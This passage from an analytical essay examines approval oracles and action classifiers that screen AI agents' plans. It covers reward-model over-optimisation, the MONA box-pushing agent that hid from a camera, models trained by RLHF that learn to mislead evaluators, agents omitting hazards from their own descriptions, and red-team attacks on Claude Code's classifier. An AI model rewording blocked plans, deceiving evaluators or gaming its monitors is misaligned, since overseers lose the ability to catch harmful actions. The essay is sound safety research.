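The 5% describes the harmful actions that the agent happened to propose when somebody measured the rate. It stops being true if the agent reacts to the veto. The simplest reaction is to reword a blocked plan and submit it again. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that a harmful plan passes within k attempts is

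1 − 0.95^k

which is 14% for three attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Real rewordings are not independent. The oracle may reject every version of some plans, while others pass as soon as the agent finds the right phrase.

Training the agent is worse than letting it retry. The harmful plans that pass may have something in common, such as splitting one long shut-off into several short ones that each look harmless. If developers train the agent by rewarding finished jobs, a blocked plan gets no reward, so the training will favour splitting. Once all the harmful plans have this feature, all 10 get through instead of 0.5. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. The oracle has not changed, so it would still catch 95% if the company tested it again on the original sample.

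*A trick for Safer GPT-N*, an essay about screening a language model's answers, offers a way to measure this optimisation pressure. In its scheme, the model forecasts disastrous newspaper headlines rather than approval, and software withholds any answer that makes such headlines more likely. Showing or withholding an answer steers the future by at most one bit per question. But according to the essay, the pressure grows with the number of questions, especially if earlier refusals influence what people ask next. People who keep asking after a string of refusals are optimising against the safety check.

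A yes or no from an approval oracle gives an agent at most one bit of information, while a forecast to two decimal places gives up to 6.7. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one item from about a million. A builder who wants the oracle only to veto plans should therefore tell the agent only whether a plan passed, limit the number of retries, and keep the oracle's decisions out of the agent's training. The last is probably the most important, because training can combine the results of millions of consultations.

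### Picking the highest forecast

Ranking plans by their forecasts and using the forecasts as a target both select plans with high forecasts. Some of these plans are good, but others have high forecasts because the forecasts are wrong. The harm depends on the kind of error, as two simple cases show.

In the first case, a plan's true value V and the oracle's error E are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. On this scale an average plan is worth 0, and a plan worth 1 is better than about 84% of the others. The oracle reports the score S = V + E. Since value and error vary equally, half of any high score is luck on average:

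E[V | S] = S / 2

When an agent picks the top-scored of N random plans, that plan therefore turns out to be only half as good as its score. But its true value still rises as N grows, at half the rate of the score, so more search is worthwhile even with an oracle this noisy.

In the second case, everything is the same except that 1 plan in 100,000 is disastrous and also gets the highest score of all. The agent will choose such a plan whenever it comes across one. The chance that there is at least one among N plans is

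1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N

The last column of the table assumes that a disaster is worth −100.

| Plans compared | Top score without disasters | True value of that plan | Chance of meeting a disaster | Average result, disasters included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.01% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.1% | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1% | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 9.5% | −7.1 |
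| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 63% | −62 |

A moderate search improves the results in both cases, but in the second they start to get worse somewhere above 100 plans and then collapse. This decline doesn't show in the score, which keeps rising. Testing the oracle on 1,000 random plans would probably not reveal the problem either, because there is a 99% chance that none of them would be disastrous.

The same oracle is far safer when used as a veto. An agent that proposes one plan at a time, without having learned what passes, will propose a disastrous plan about once in 100,000 jobs, while an agent that picks the best of 1,000 plans for every job will carry one out about once in 100 jobs.

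The table makes an agent with a target look safer than it is, because it assumes random sampling. A capable agent can start from a decent plan, change it a little, keep the changes that raise the forecast, and within a few hundred steps reach a plan that random sampling would very rarely produce. The table may also make ranking look safer than it is. If a planner has learned from past forecasts, the five plans it offers already come from a long search, so the relevant N is much larger than five.

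### Measurements of over-optimised reward models

A reward model, which predicts how people would rate a language model's answers, is the closest existing thing to an approval oracle used as a target. Developers train the language model to raise the predicted rating. They have long known that this improves the answers at first but eventually makes them worse, which they call over-optimisation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. One large reward model played the part of the human judges, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers then selected answers that a small model scored highly, and checked them with the large one. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the curve

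R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would otherwise have written, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at d = α/β. If the peak were at d = 2, the best number of answers to choose from would be about 150. With larger reward models, the true score began to fall only after more selection.

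This curve follows the same pattern as the last column of the table, but changes less sharply. It comes from a setting in which bad answers cause no further harm, so it shows that selection can make the oracle's forecasts unreliable, but provides little evidence about disasters.

In a more recent example with real people, Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on shoppers' immediate ratings. The training improved those ratings, which were all it measured, and buyers were pleased until they learned whether their purchases met their needs. Using the same ratings to rank two or three honest product descriptions would probably have done much less damage.

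### Wanting the evaluation or wanting the thing

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that using a forecast as a target is a mistake however good the forecast is, because an agent aligned to evaluations of its plans is not aligned to whatever the evaluations are about.

Turner gives the example of a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. He may act the same at first either way. But if he cares about her evaluation, he has more and more reason to look for ways to fool her as he gets cleverer, since fooling her is as good to him as working. He has no such reason if he cares about working hard and behaving well.

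In the general version of the argument, an actor proposes plans and tries to get high scores from a grader. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the actor aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so any plan that gets an absurdly high estimate succeeds. Turner calls this a system at odds with itself, because one part tries to trick the grader while the other tries not to be tricked. A better grader does not remove this conflict. Turner estimates about a 95% chance that we will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

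The argument counts against making predicted approval an agent's target, and hardly at all against using it to veto plans or rank a few of them. It does not depend on the actor tampering with any machinery, since the grader could be an imaginary Albert Einstein who thinks about each plan for a week. It also does not count against grading an agent's behaviour during training, because a reward changes an agent without necessarily becoming what the agent wants. Turner accepts that a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is not doing anything dangerous, since the feeling is a means of choosing rather than the goal. A water agent that wants the valve fixed and ranks three schedules is in much the same position.

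Critics reply that instilling values directly faces the same difficulty at an earlier stage. The mother has only her own judgment to rely on when she teaches her child good values. He might learn to value challenges that require hard work, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. Similarly, developers who want an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds. An agent that skillfully pursues a slightly wrong value is dangerous even when it has no grader to fool.

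Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect, since people love their mothers without an exact definition of love. He adds that an agent that values diamonds would want to avoid plans that deceive it about diamonds, while an agent that wants high scores would seek out such plans. This is a real difference, but the critics have a good answer to part of it. A diamond-making AI might find a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. Because it wants efficiency, it will keep checking how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so its search will push toward cases where its concept of a diamond is least reliable, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

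Turner and the critics also disagree about how well a grader has to perform. Critics point out that a grader can have errors as long as the agent cannot find and exploit them. Grant-makers read thousands of proposals, some written to exploit their weaknesses, and manage by scrutinising the proposals more closely. Turner responds that somebody designing a charity from scratch would be foolish to fill it with people whose only aim was to impress the funders.

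The dispute matters less for an approval oracle than it might seem, because both sides can agree to use the oracle as a veto. If direct training has given the agent decent but imperfect values, a separate check will catch some of its mistakes. The check does not have to be unbeatable if the agent is not trying to beat it. Whether an agent would accept such a check is a separate problem.

### A language model as the utility function

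Some people have suggested making a language model's forecast of human judgment the agent's utility function, the quantity that its choices maximise. The agent would describe each possible future in words, and the model would estimate whether people would call it better than the present. This could get around critics' objection to the original proposal, that a capable machine would know what humans want and not care. The model's understanding of human values would be the agent's only goal, so there would be no gap between understanding those values and having them.

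This answers the objection, but it directs the agent's full intelligence at exploiting the model's errors. Optimisation can separate things that normally occur together. For example, telling the truth and not getting caught lying amount to the same policy for someone who lies badly, but to very different policies for someone who lies well. A model that has seen mostly bad liars may not have learned to distinguish them. An agent that maximises the model's forecast will find the futures in which such distinctions matter and the model fails to draw them.

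Defenders of using a language model as an agent's utility function say that models become harder to fool as they grow. They expect that agents of moderate ability, at least, won't plan well enough to find inputs that mislead the model. That seems plausible, and such an agent is probably much less dangerous than one that wants only paper clips. But nothing guarantees that the model will remain hard enough to fool as agents improve, and a builder can get much of the benefit without relying on this by using the model only to veto actions.

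### Whether the mistakes stay mild

Christiano expected that slightly worse approval forecasts would make an approval-directed agent behave slightly worse, not catastrophically. His supporters add that such an agent takes the most approved action now instead of planning to collect as much approval as possible over its lifetime, so it has little reason to seize power or resist correction to gain later rewards.

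In the first of the two cases above, this is right. If the errors have standard deviation σ instead of 1, the top-scored of N plans has an average true value of

m / √(1 + σ²)

where m is what a perfect oracle would achieve. With ten plans, m is 1.54. The result falls to 1.09 when σ is 1 and to 0.49 when σ is 3, and it approaches 0 as the forecasts become pure noise. Even a terrible oracle leaves the agent no worse off than choosing at random.

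In the second case, the claim fails. Removing every ordinary error would raise the value of normal choices but would not lower the chance of a disaster. That chance depends only on how many plans the agent compares and on the one plan in 100,000 that is disastrous but overrated. An oracle can therefore be nearly perfect on average and still fail suddenly. If the overrated plans were average instead of disastrous, comparing many plans would remove much of the agent's advantage but do no further harm, so the severity of the worst overrated plans matters most.

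The number of options the agent chooses from therefore matters a lot. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur chooses among perhaps 30 moves, which would give a 0.03% chance of meeting a disaster in the second case. One small step also can't easily be disastrous, and Hugh judges the next one. Turner makes an exception for short lists like this. But an agent that writes its plans in English has vastly more options, since 100 words with ten reasonable choices for each give 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Christiano's claim therefore holds fairly well for small steps chosen from a short list, but poorly for an agent that can propose any paragraph.

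MONA, the training method from Farquhar and colleagues, keeps approval as a target but removes some of the pressure. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it:

credit for step t = r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward and for the overseer's approval of that step:

credit for step t = r(t) + approval(t)

An agent trained this way gains nothing from setting up a trick at step 1 that earns reward at step 5, unless the overseer approves of step 1. One of the experiments used a simple simulated world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole and a camera is supposed to stop it after the first box. An agent given ordinary training blocked the camera's view with a box and then kept pushing boxes into the hole. The MONA agent did not block the camera, because the overseer saw no good reason to put a box there.

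This supports Christiano's hope when a scheme takes several steps, but it does not help when a single step, such as a long written plan, can contain the whole problem. Training would still push the agent towards any individual step that the overseer overrates. MONA and a short menu therefore work best together.

### Action checkers in use

Existing systems mostly use a judgment model as a veto. An early example is an agent built for Jiminy Cricket, a collection of 25 text adventure games from 2021 in which researchers had labelled the harmful and helpful things a player could do. The agent learned to score points, while a language model trained on the ETHICS dataset judged the morality of each action. If that judgment g passed a threshold τ, the software lowered the agent's estimate Q of what the action was worth:

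Q′ = Q − γ if g > τ, and Q′ = Q otherwise

A large enough penalty γ works as a veto. The agents behaved less immorally and scored about as many points as before. That was encouraging, but these agents chose among short commands in games and were much too weak to look for flaws in the judge.

Agents that operate computers need a check on far more varied actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that can browse the web, write code and handle files. Its developers sort types of action by whether they are always, sometimes or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For clicks and other doubtful cases, a language model decides whether the user needs to approve. This is close to Drexler's suggestion that an agent should stop and ask when it expects concern, and a false alarm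 only interrupts the user.

Claude Code's classifier goes further by replacing the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow most actions before they reach the classifier, including reading files and editing a project's own files. For the rest, such as running commands, a fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders anything the first stage flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

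| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In the example with 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, the first stage alone would let 0.7 harmful actions through and stop about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would let 1.7 harmful actions through and stop only 40 harmless ones. Anthropic chose to use both stages because people who are interrupted too often tend to turn the protection off. The 17% miss rate for both stages comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

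In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. These misses are particularly relevant to an approval oracle because the difficult part was judging what the user would approve of. Rewriting the classifier's instructions did not solve this problem without unacceptable trade-offs.

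Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's messages from its classifier is also worth copying. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent cannot argue that an action is safe or that the user has already agreed. The classifier got worse at detecting overeager actions when the engineers included the agent's messages and the results of its commands. An approval oracle cannot work from commands alone, because a simulated resident needs to know what a shut-off means. But separate software could write a description from the agent's raw plan, so that the agent never addresses the oracle directly.

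A veto should also be compared with human review. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Even so, the classifier's advantage is large enough that a veto with obvious flaws could be much safer than a tired person.

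*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex runs in a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews only its requests to act outside that area. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

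Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the agent because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat a permission rule as an obstacle. They report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. They also monitor Codex for attempts to game the reviewer.

### When the agent answers back

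Both companies' systems give the agent a reason when they block an action, so it can usually find another route after a false alarm. The reasons also give the agent far more than one bit of information about what triggers the check. Anthropic therefore stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI also stops it after repeated refusals. If each attempt at a harmful plan has an independent 5% chance of passing, as assumed earlier, a limit of three attempts keeps the total chance to 14%. But these limits apply within one session, and would not stop an agent from learning across thousands of sessions if developers trained it on the results.

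Outsiders' attacks on Anthropic's classifier show how much its miss rate depends on who chooses the actions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared the ones that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to new attacks, but it required someone to find the weaknesses and report them, which an agent that had learned to exploit them would not do.

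Ambiguous requests produced a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product on tasks that didn't make clear what the agent was allowed to touch. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, or 81%. This is partly because edits within a project never reach the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% for the kinds of action that do. More than half of the 253 actions in the test exceeded the user's permission, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It does show that the miss rate can rise from 17% on one set of cases to 81% on another without any change to the classifier or any attempt by an agent to deceive it.

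Good judgments of single actions also don't guarantee safe results over a whole task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) first had guardrails sort 324 proposed computer actions into allowed, unrelated and unsafe. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time. The paper then paired it with an agent on 45 tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, which it can do by deleting the entire browsing history.

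Without the guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent still finished 28 safely, and unsafe results fell only to 15. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been going well. The agent could revise a blocked action twice before the run ended. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead an agent are also hard for a guardrail to recognise. If so, the agent's and guardrail's errors are not independent, and a builder can't estimate their combined risk by multiplying their failure rates. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But missing the same hazards is a particular risk when the agent and the oracle have learned from the same text.

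Sometimes the text a checker reads doesn't contain the information that would reveal the harm. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on 682 tasks with a hidden danger. The agent caused harm in 19.7% of them without any check, and in 14.8 to 18.8% when one of five existing systems judged the text of its commands. In one task, the agent runs a script called "check-deps", whose name suggests that it checks the project's components. The script also reads a file of passwords and tries to send it out, but nothing in the request or the command indicates this.

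## Actions whose effects the judges cannot see

Most people who read the command to run "check-deps" would probably have approved it. An approval oracle could have predicted this correctly, and the script would still have tried to send out the passwords. A more accurate oracle would not have helped, because the people whose approval it predicted would themselves have been mistaken.

### A correct forecast and contaminated water

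Suppose the pipe under the district runs past an old petrol station, and the agent's sensors show that petrol has leaked into the ground. Pressure in the pipe normally keeps groundwater out, but during a shut-off groundwater can seep in through cracks. The agent's engineering model gives a 70% chance that, when the supply comes back at five in the morning, the water will contain benzene, which can cause leukaemia and which nobody would taste. The description the agent sends to the oracle covers the streets, the hours and the failing valve, but not the petrol.

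Suppose that 91% of residents would approve of the shut-off if they knew the water would stay clean, and 5% if they knew it would not. Residents who have read only the description think contamination is very unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 1%. Their approval is

0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.90

If they had the agent's data, it would be

0.30 × 0.91 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.31

The query is about what residents would say after reading the description, so 0.90 is correct, and a telephone poll would confirm it. Predicting whether residents would approve in hindsight would not help much either, because those who fell ill years later would be unlikely to blame the shut-off.

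### Who writes the description

An agent whose goal is to fix the valve has a reason to leave the benzene out of its description. If separate software writes the description from the agent's raw plan, the agent no longer influences the wording, but the description could still omit the benzene because the plan lists only valves and times. The benzene appears only in the sensor data, so the software would have to read that data and work out what it means for the plan. Software that can do this is about as capable as the agent, so the builder needs a reason to trust it too.

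*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers train an AI on feedback from people who see only part of what it does. In the main example, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the assistant can hide the error message if an installation fails. The paper assumes that the user rates what probably happened, given the log, which is the same calculation that gave 0.90 for the shut-off. Training then favours whatever looks best to the user.

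They prove that if the behaviour that looks best is not the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means scoring better by making people overestimate the results. Overjustification means sacrificing real value so that people don't underestimate the results. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting showing how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

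Which of these an agent learns depends on how suspicious the judge is. Suppose residents notice that a description contains no water test, and think there is a probability p that the agent is hiding a bad result. Their approval is then

(1 − p) × 0.91 + p × 0.05 = 0.91 − 0.86p

This is above the 0.80 cut-off when p is below about 0.13, so the agent can leave out the test and still pass the cut-off if residents are trusting. If residents are very suspicious, the agent might attach forty pages of test results to every minor repair.

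A description can also mislead by what it includes. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A remark that the water agent has completed 400 repairs without a fault could therefore raise the forecast, even though it is irrelevant to the petrol. A builder should probably leave the agent's record out of the description, or describe it in the same words every time.

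Experiments with people suggest that training for approval makes this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The developers had not intended this. These models are old by now, but newer ones are probably better at persuading people, who still have only a few minutes to judge each answer.

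One response is to work out what people believed when they gave their feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes people who watched a video of a robot hand and thought the hand was holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes counting their praise as praise for holding the ball. Under this method, the water company would record the 0.90 as approval of a shut-off that leaves the water clean. The paper is theoretical and gives conditions under which the method can fully recover what people value.

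Lang and colleagues tried a related correction on simulated judges whose beliefs they knew exactly. It produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, nobody can learn from the user's feedback how much the user minds the suppression. The correction also only helps the company interpret approvals, and nobody can learn from it that tonight's shut-off isn't the one the residents have in mind.

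### Eliciting latent knowledge

The agent knows about the benzene and could be asked, but it is hard to train a model to answer such questions honestly. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained why in 2021 and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. As Hubinger and colleagues describe it, developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. If someone tampers with the camera in a vault, the model may correctly predict a picture of a diamond while its internal representation of the vault contains no diamond. A planner that chose actions based on such predictions could easily pick one that makes people look happy on camera.

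The developers want to ask the model whether the diamond is really there, so they train it on questions whose answers they can check. The model might become a direct translator, which reports what it internally represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they have. Asked how likely the water is to contain benzene, a direct translator would answer 70%, and a simulator of the residents would answer 1%.

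Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, developers train a model on the labels, and every label is right. A model that predicts whether a program works and a model that predicts what the engineer will say then give identical answers throughout training. They differ only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where the developers most need the model. If the training method doesn't favor one model over another that does equally well, it may produce either.

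The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict. An honest model then loses marks whenever the engineer is wrong, so every model with a perfect score simulates the engineer. Friedl and colleagues add that their results also apply to systems that are not agents.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that honest models are unlikely. Real training methods are more likely to produce some models than others, for example simpler ones, and a model that reports what it already represents may be simpler than one that works out what an engineer would think. Friedl and colleagues also consider only methods that evaluate a model by its behaviour. Methods that inspect its internal workings might do better.

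An approval oracle is a human simulator by design, although Friedl and colleagues treat human simulation as a failure. An oracle that returned 0.31 for the agent's description would be wrong, because 90% of residents would approve. If the description names the street, an oracle trained on text about the petrol station could even represent contamination as likely while correctly predicting that residents won't think of it.

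A builder could instead ask the oracle to predict idealised approval, meaning whether residents would approve if they knew everything relevant. But the oracle then has to supply the relevant facts itself, so the builder again needs to elicit what it knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes doing this by training the model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and then asking it to answer as an ideal one would. The proposal relies on evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

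The water company could collect judgments from residents who had read a description, residents who had spent an afternoon with an engineer, and engineers who had seen the sensor data. This seems useful even if the ideal evaluator is out of reach, because the company can check the model's predictions at each of these levels. But if the model is asked to predict someone more expert than the best engineers, it might predict someone who only sounds more expert, and the company would have no judgments from that level to correct it.

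### Asking about consequences instead

The main alternative is to ask a predictor what will happen rather than what people will think of it. For example, the answer to "Will the water contain benzene?" doesn't depend on what residents have read. But an ordinary language model would answer by predicting what somebody would write about the water, and people write many things that are false, self-serving or out of date.

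Scientist AI, the design for a predictor without goals, is meant to separate claims from facts through its training data. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that has stated its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made this statement on a certain date, but not whether the product is safe. According to Bengio and colleagues, software would label nearly everything people have written as a claim, with its source and date. It would record only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as plain facts.

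The Predictor then has to learn whether claims are true, even though the dataset doesn't label most of them as true or false. Bengio and colleagues require it to treat the truth of each claim as one possible explanation for why someone made it. Suppose the water company says the water is safe, residents complain of headaches, and a laboratory measures benzene in a sample. Contamination would explain both the headaches and the measurement, and a wish to avoid panic would explain the company's statement, so the Predictor should give contamination a high probability. It can likewise learn that the Flat Earth Society makes certain claims while giving those claims a low probability, because they conflict with most of the other data.

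For the shut-off, the same Predictor could therefore predict both whether residents would say they approve and whether the water will contain benzene. An approval oracle predicts only what people would say.

The guardrail in this design uses the answers about facts, and blocks an action that would raise the log-odds of a harm too much compared with doing nothing. Suppose the chance of benzene in the water is 70% with the shut-off and 2% without it. The rise is

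ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 4.7

A limit that allowed small risks to double would be about 0.7, so the guardrail would block the plan. As long as the Predictor has the sensor data, this result doesn't depend on the residents' opinion or the agent's description. Lu and Bengio describe the same check for a software patch. The Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix a weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with limits set in advance.

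Bengio and colleagues concede that their design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They rely on the Predictor explaining its answers in sentences, each with a probability that affects the final forecast. A misleading explanation should make its predictions worse, which training penalises. But this works only for knowledge that the Predictor can put into words, and it might represent things that never appear in any explanation. Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because serious harm would still take many coordinated errors.

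The labels may not determine what the Predictor learns "true" to mean, either. Most of the data fit "X is true" and "a careful expert would say X" equally well, because the two differ only where careful experts are wrong. Measurements and proofs push the Predictor towards the intended meaning, but they are scarce outside science and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues assume that the intended meaning will carry over to other subjects, and say that experiments must check this. For questions about benzene, which laboratories measure routinely, the approach still seems much more promising than asking an ordinary language model.

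### The exploding slot machine

A guardrail based on predicted harm also needs a rule for when it is uncertain how the world works. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' estimates could hide a correct warning from one of them. Following the most worried member is safe but may rule out almost everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

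Suppose the guardrail blocks any plan with more than a 5% chance of harm, and there are three theories about the pipe's condition. There is an 80% chance that the pipe is sound, a 15% chance that it has small cracks, and a 5% chance that it has large ones. The chance of contamination is 1% if the pipe is sound, 4% if it has small cracks, and 60% if it has large ones.

| Rule | Estimated chance of harm | Decision |
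|---|---|---|
| Average over the theories | 4.4% | Go ahead |
| Worst plausible theory, with α = 0.1 | 4% | Go ahead |
| Worst plausible theory, with α = 0.01 | 60% | Block |
| Theory with the highest plausibility × harm | 60% | Block |

A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the total probability of itself and all likelier theories. The theory of large cracks has probability 0.05 and that total is 1.00, so it counts as plausible when α is 0.01 but not when α is 0.1.

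The researchers tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had a random set of up to ten features, which the agent could see. Some features added 1 to a lever's average payout and the others added nothing, but the agent had to learn which from experience. Each payout varied randomly around the lever's average. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended in a death. The threshold was the expected average payout of the best lever, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each rule and several limits on the estimated chance of harm.

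For comparison, they included a rule with unfair access to the true probabilities. With a strict limit, its agents almost never died. With a limit of 10%, they often did, because small risks add up. If every action has a 10% chance of killing the agent, the chance of dying within 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. To keep the total risk over those 25 turns below 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.04%. The water agent takes far more than 25 actions, so a limit that seems strict for a single repair could allow far too much risk over a year.

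With the rule that averaged the theories, no agents died under a strict limit, but many died under a looser one, and they generally earned less than with the cheating rule. With α close to 1, the rule based on the worst plausible theory blocked very little. Its agents died often but earned more, until the limit was so loose that early deaths reduced their earnings too. With α close to 0, the same rule blocked almost everything, so few agents died but they earned little. Values in between did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule that picked a single theory by plausibility and harm was about as cautious as the worst-theory rule with a low α.

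Using the worst plausible theory is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If α is below δ times the probability that the guardrail initially gave the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never too low. But the slot machine had 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of paying features, all equally likely at first. For 95% confidence, α would therefore have to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. That is at the cautious end, where the agent can do very little, so the guarantee was not much use in this experiment. A water supply has vastly more possible theories than a slot machine.

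Bengio and colleagues also describe a version of the problem with the camera. Suppose the water company tests for bacteria after each shut-off, and bacteria have been the only hazard so far. The theories "harm means that people fall ill" and "harm means that the test finds something" then fit the records equally well. The first time benzene gets through, the records show no harm, which counts as evidence for the wrong theory. Before that happens, a cautious guardrail would still treat both theories as possible. It could then block the first attempt to interfere with the tests, but only if somebody has decided that such interference also counts as harm.

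### Who decides what counts as harm

The slot machine came with a definition of harm, which a town lacks. A parent with a newborn might consider benzene at a tenth of the legal limit harmful, while the company's engineers might not. Lu and Bengio leave these decisions to people, who set the unacceptable harms, the risk limits and the decisions that need human approval. This works for disasters such as poisoning, which nearly everyone agrees are harmful. For smaller harms, the builder has to write rules again and will forget something, which was the original reason for wanting an approval oracle. For example, a guardrail that checks for illness, floods and fires would not block a shut-off on the night of a religious festival.

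The Predictor can't settle the question as a matter of fact. Bengio and colleagues have it treat contested moral claims as things people have said, and they don't guarantee that it would find the moral truth, if there is one. It can learn that most of the town calls something harmful, but that only lets it forecast human judgment. The 2024 paper leaves the definition of harm to later work, and mentions that a language model encoding human preferences might supply one, though perhaps unreliably. Such a model would do much the same job as an approval oracle.

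### Forecasting the effects, then the approval

The two kinds of forecast fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. In the first query, a predictor uses all the agent's data to forecast what the plan will do. Software puts the answer into a description, and a second query is used to forecast whether residents would approve of a plan with those effects. For the shut-off past the petrol station, the approval forecast falls from 0.90 to about 0.31, and the agent drops the plan.

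This resembles the earlier formula for hindsight approval, but that formula depends on what residents will find out. Under the combined design, residents are told about effects they would never have discovered, such as the benzene.

The design also uses the human simulator for the right task, predicting whether residents would accept a risk of benzene, since this requires a model that answers as they would. For the query about effects, which concerns the benzene itself, the model must report what the evidence supports, even if nobody in the town would believe it. Any remaining problem of latent knowledge is in this second query.

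The table compares the combined design with its two parts on four invented plans. The harm guardrail checks for illness, floods and fires.

| Plan | Harm guardrail | Approval of the agent's description | Approval of the forecast effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-off beside the leaked petrol | Blocks | Passes | Blocks |
| Shut-off on the night of a festival | Passes | Blocks | Blocks |
| Leak test that turns the water blue, described without saying the dye is harmless | Passes | Blocks | Passes |
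| Repair with a sealant that nobody knows is toxic | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The combined design does at least as well as either part in each case, but it doesn't help with the sealant. It would also do badly if the predictor missed the petrol or if the description of the effects was wrong.

The closest experiment so far, the one with the shopping chatbots, is encouraging. Besides collecting ratings, Liang and colleagues scored each shopper's result, giving 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. Shoppers averaged 0.43 with the chatbot trained on ratings of simulated outcomes, but −0.16 with the one trained on immediate ratings, which is worse than if they had bought nothing.

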